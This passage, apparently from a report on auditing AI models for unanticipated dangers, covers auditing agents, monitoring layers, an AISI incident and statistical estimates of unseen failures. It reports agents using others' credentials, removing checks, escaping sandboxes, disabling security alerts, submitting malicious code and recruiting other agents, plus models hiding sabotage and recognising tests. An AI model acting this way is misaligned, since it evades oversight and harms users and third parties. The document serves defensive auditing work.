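| Chat, and a tool that gets the model to write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, and a tool that gets the model to continue plain text | 58.0% |

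For the last three tools, another model wrote a varied set of prompts. The tools worked without access to the tested model's internals, but they aren't available in an ordinary chat window, so a verifier should ask for them in its agreement.

The Petri summaries made the investigator slightly worse overall. In attempts where it read them, it questioned the model only about a third as often, and in half of those attempts it used the questions to check ideas that came from Petri. It more often found the model that defers to users (41 of 64 attempts, up from 17), but less often found the one that cares strongly about animal welfare (37 of 64, down from 60). A human verifier who begins by reading the developer's test results could easily make the same mistake. Searching first and reading the results afterwards would be safer.

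All the tools performed poorly on the models that were hardest to question. These models had learned their behaviour from examples rather than written descriptions, and had the most rigorous training against confessing. The average success rate on them was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Real problems may be even harder to find, since Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that such narrow training may leave traces that are unusually easy to detect.

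An earlier experiment suggests that adding more agents has limited value. For Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, researchers gave agents the same hidden objective that the human teams had looked for. A single agent found it in 13% of attempts and tended to fixate on its first idea. When the researchers ran many agents at once and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%. If the attempts were independent and the pooling never overlooked a right answer, just four agents would do as well:

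1 − 0.87^4 ≈ 43%.

Anthropic ran "many" agents, so they were probably repeating each other's mistakes, or the pooling step discarded some right answers. The most useful tools for this task looked inside the model or searched its training data, and both require the developer's cooperation.

Another of Anthropic's agents held hundreds of conversations in parallel and found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, though a person had to review the many suspicious transcripts it produced. One reader commented that it missed some of the more dangerous behaviours, including deliberately poor research and code rigged to pass tests. Sheshadri and colleagues saw something similar with rigged code. One of their tools picked up signals about programming problems, but the agents responded with generic questions about puzzles and never identified the rigging.

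OpenAI gives its auditor agents a lot of computing power and lets them change the task and the environment as they go. The agents have caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, trying to leave their restricted environment to recover lost data, and inventing replacement records without telling the user. OpenAI plans to share more results. Outsiders can't use these findings to estimate how much the agents missed without knowing how many attempts the agents made and how often each behaviour appeared.

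### Reading what models have done

Training and everyday use produce enormous records of what models do, including in situations that no tester arranged. OpenAI disclosed one case that a tester would have been unlikely to anticipate. A user had told an agent not to send Slack messages, and the agent took this to include automated security alerts and switched them off.

Nobody can read all the records, so developers use software to pick out the suspicious ones. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four automated layers: probes that monitor a model's internal activity, a reviewing model, an investigative agent, and a fully automated investigation. People then respond to what these layers find. The first layer is the weak point, because people may never see a behaviour that it doesn't flag. A verifier should therefore read a random sample of unflagged transcripts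 as well as the flagged ones.

The search should also look at the worst transcripts rather than the averages. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's own audit by training three models to sabotage the company's work and mixing them with two harmless ones. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts from roughly 700 seeds. Its summary reports and average scores exposed only one saboteur. Bowman, who didn't know which models were which, identified all five correctly within two hours by reading the highest-scoring transcripts.

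The judge had flagged the sabotage in nearly all the individual transcripts, but it no longer showed once the software averaged thousands of scores. One of the most useful scores was for bizarre behaviour, which is a good argument for including a category that isn't tied to any known danger. The result is less reassuring about models that hide what they are doing, because these models had not been trained to conceal their sabotage, and one wrote about its "hidden goal" in its own reasoning.

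Records of real use also reveal problems only after they occur. Chiodo wants auditors to find ways to sample a model's behavior without the model detecting that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that random samples of real interactions don't "let you anticipate new problems before they happen".

OpenAI partly addresses this by taking past conversations, removing identifying details, and asking a new model to continue from the same point. To test agents, it has another model imitate the responses of software tools. A verifier could use such replays to see how an unreleased model handles thousands of real situations. But the conversations come from people who were using an older model, so they won't include the new requests that a new ability will attract.

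### Investigating incidents

After an incident, investigators have a real failure to work from, as AISI did in July. After the alert, staff found a malicious code submission in one run, stopped all related evaluations and isolated the machines, all within about an hour. They then reviewed all 122 runs using automated scans and expert readers, and catalogued 19 actions outside the limits of the exercise. AISI is now checking its past evaluations for similar behaviour it may have missed.

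| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Agents misbehaved in 10 of 122 runs, but the runs weren't independent, so 8% isn't a reliable estimate of how often agents misbehave. One agent left public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found and used the accounts and files it had left behind. Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent. AISI declines to estimate how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

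The investigation was more useful for finding causes. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules. But agents also broke out of the exercise's limits when the instructions were correct, so the mistake can't be the whole explanation. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, and nobody had told the agents to leave strangers alone. Evaluators can design new tests around each of these causes, such as giving an agent an impossible task and watching whom it approaches.

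The method depends on somebody noticing the first incident. AISI's alert came from general security monitoring, and an agent using an ordinary connection might not have triggered it. A maintainer stopped the worst attempt by refusing the code. OpenAI likewise learned a great deal from the Hugging Face attack after an outside organisation had been harmed.

### Estimating what remains unseen

All these searches end with a list of what people found. Statisticians have two simple methods for estimating from the list itself how much is missing.

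I. J. Good published the first in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. Suppose a verifier reads a random sample of 2,000 transcripts and sorts the failures into types. Some types appear dozens of times, and 8 appear exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next transcript shows a new type is

8 ÷ 2,000 = 0.4%.

To see why, imagine the verifier had read the same 2,000 transcripts in a random order. The last one would have shown a new failure only if that failure appeared nowhere else in the sample, which is true of 8 transcripts (assuming none contains two such failures). The chance that the last transcript showed a new failure is therefore 8 in 2,000, and the chance for the next transcript is about the same.

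With only 8 such types, the estimate is rough, and the real figure could easily be half or double. It measures how often new types of failure will appear, not how many types there are. For a model that has a million conversations a day, 0.4% is 4,000 a day with a type of failure the verifier never saw. These failures probably belong to many rare types, because a single type that common would have appeared about eight times in the sample.

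The other method, capture-recapture, comes from counting animals. Biologists mark some of the fish in a lake, release them, and see how many of the next catch have marks. For AI models, two teams search separately. Suppose the first finds 20 problems and the second finds 15, with 10 in common. The second team found half of the first team's problems, so it presumably finds about half of all problems. Its 15 would then be half of

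20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30.

Together the teams have found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 dangers, which leaves about 5 undiscovered. The usual 95% range for the total is roughly 25 to 36, so anywhere from none to about eleven may remain.

The teams have to work independently. If a manager gives biology to one and hacking to the other, they may find only 2 of the same problems, and the formula gives 150. If the teams share notes, the overlap grows and the estimate becomes too low.

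A verifier with only one team could plant some problems, as Anthropic did. If a search finds 7 of 10 planted problems and 14 real ones, the verifier can estimate that there are 14 ÷ 0.7 = 20 real problems in all. This works only if the planted problems are about as hard to find as the real ones.

### When the estimates mislead

Both methods assume that every problem has some chance of being found by the people searching. Suppose that, besides the 30 problems in the example, there are another 30 that neither team would recognise because both trained in the same field. The teams would still find the same problems, so the formula would still give 30 when the true number is 60. Good-Turing has the same weakness, because readers can only count failures that they recognise. Two teams that use the same AI model to search may share even more blind spots than two groups of people. Using teams from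 different professions with different AI tools would help, but nobody can show that two teams share no blind spots.

**Rare catastrophes** are a problem even for a perfect reader. A behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 runs has only a 2% chance of appearing in a sample of 2,000:

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^2,000 ≈ 2%.

If people run a model a million times a month, a behavior that occurs once in 100,000 runs will happen about ten times a month. To have a 95% chance of seeing it once, a verifier would have to read about 300,000 transcripts. Neither estimate accounts for severity, so the next new type of behavior could be a rude reply or a working plan for an attack. OpenAI gives rarity as one of its reasons for using auditor agents, which try to elicit bad behavior instead of waiting for it. But transcripts from such agents, like a financial auditor's pick of the largest payments, aren't a random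 sample, so the verifier can't apply the Good-Turing formula to them and needs to read randomly chosen transcripts as well.

The estimates also apply only to the conditions under which the sample was collected. OpenAI acknowledges that its internal transcripts reflect how its own researchers work and may not generalise to other settings. A verifier would learn even less about agents with internet access from a sample of customer-service chats. Conditions can also change within a single exercise, as in the AISI runs, where earlier agents left behind tools that later ones could use.

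Test recognition is harder to correct for, because it can bias the whole sample. If a model behaves well whenever it notices a test, a verifier could read 2,000 clean transcripts, find no type of failure that appears exactly once, and so estimate the chance of a new type at zero. thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added measures to make its scenarios more realistic, but OpenAI warns that the next generation of models may easily recognise a test environment that fooled the last one.

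Models may also react to the person asking. In August Transluce gave models the same tasks while changing who they appeared to be talking to. The effects were small on average, but when the models thought they were talking to staff at an AI company, they tended to answer more cautiously and reason longer. Some older models revealed in their reasoning that they had recognised the person, but Steinhardt told Krywko that this is no longer visible in newer ones.

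*AuditBench* includes an exaggerated version of this, a planted behaviour in which the model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally. The investigator rarely discovered this through ordinary chat. When it could get the model to write the user's messages, the model produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The investigator then identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts on the models with lighter training against confessing. A verifier could try the same method, and could also run part of its search from accounts that look like ordinary customers'.

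Models sometimes behave worse in tests than in real use. OpenAI studied models that reason a lot about what a test is looking for, and found that they respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. This may be because a model that believes a situation is artificial sees no harm in ignoring a warning. Models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use, so the tests were still useful for comparing models. But a verifier can't correct for models recognizing tests by adding a safety margin if it doesn't know whether this makes them look safer or less safe than they are.

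Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR there is fairly strong evidence that today's models don't game their tasks for the sake of any very long-term goal. If he is right, the most frightening explanation for a clean test result, that the model is hiding a plan from every tester, is unlikely for now. But a model can behave differently when it recognises a test even if it has no such plan, so a clean result could still be misleading.

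### What a verifier can honestly conclude

A verifier can report on what the developer did to look for unanticipated dangers, but cannot confirm that a model has none. There are no criteria for such a claim, and nobody could list the evidence that would settle it.

Evaluators already write in this cautious style. In *Scheming research*, published on 9 July 2026, Apollo Research reported that its assessors "did not find evidence" that GPT-5.6 Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the models they compared it with. Less than three weeks later, an agent running the same model, with its hacking filters off, took two of the unsanctioned actions in AISI's exercise. Apollo's conclusion can still be true, because it concerned only scheming and compared the model with others that may also be risky. But a reader who took it as reassurance about dangers in general would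 have been wrong.

A limited-assurance conclusion about a search could read like this (the details are invented):

> The company states that it searched version 4 of Model X between 1 March and 30 April, using the methods and 2,000 transcripts described in Appendix C, and that Appendix D lists every type of failure it found. Based on the procedures we performed, nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe this statement is materially misstated. We express no conclusion on whether the model has dangers that the search did not find. This conclusion lapses under the conditions in Appendix E.

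Reasonable assurance would strengthen the second sentence but leave the third unchanged.

The estimate of five undiscovered problems belongs in the developer's safety case rather than in the conclusion, where readers could mistake it for something the verifier had confirmed. The safety case can list it among its residual doubts, which are reasons the argument might be wrong that nobody has managed to remove.

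| Residual doubt | What the search showed | What would reduce the doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Problems that both teams overlooked | About 5 more problems, not counting shared blind spots | A third team from other professions, using other AI tools |
| Severe failures rarer than about 1 in 700 transcripts | None in 2,000 | Agents that steer the model towards failure, and a larger sample |
| Better behaviour in tests than in real use | The model mentioned being tested in 120 transcripts | Comparison with records of real use |
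| Many agents working together | Nothing, because every run used one agent | Large groups of agents in a well-isolated system |
| Requests that staff never make | Nothing, because all the transcripts came from staff | A gradual release with close monitoring |

The 1 in 700 figure comes from a rule of thumb. If no severe failure appears in a random sample of 2,000 runs, the true rate is probably below 3 ÷ 2,000, or 0.15%. There could still be up to 150 severe failures in every 100,000 runs.

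Someone senior at the developer should sign each doubt to show that they have accepted it, and the verifier should check that the list still includes all of its own doubts. A vague entry such as "unknown risks may remain" is useless because it is true of every model and doesn't suggest what to test, whereas "every run used one agent" suggests a test with several agents.

An expiry condition is just as important, and AISI's experience shows why. It had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier generations of models, and it admits that it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models improved. A written condition would have forced it to reconsider. For the invented Model X, the conclusion could lapse when any of the following happens:

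- Six months pass.
- The developer trains the model further or releases a new version.
- The model gets new tools, wider internet access or permission to work for longer without supervision.
- A new group of people starts using it.
- An incident occurs that fits none of the types in Appendix D.
- A fresh sample contains far more new failures than the first one predicted.

The last condition makes the Good-Turing estimate testable. If the estimate of 0.4% is about right, a second random sample of 2,000 transcripts, taken a month after release, should contain about 8 with a type of failure not found in the first. If it contains 25, either the first sample was unrepresentative or people are using the model in new ways, and the developer should stop citing the verifier's conclusion until someone has searched again.
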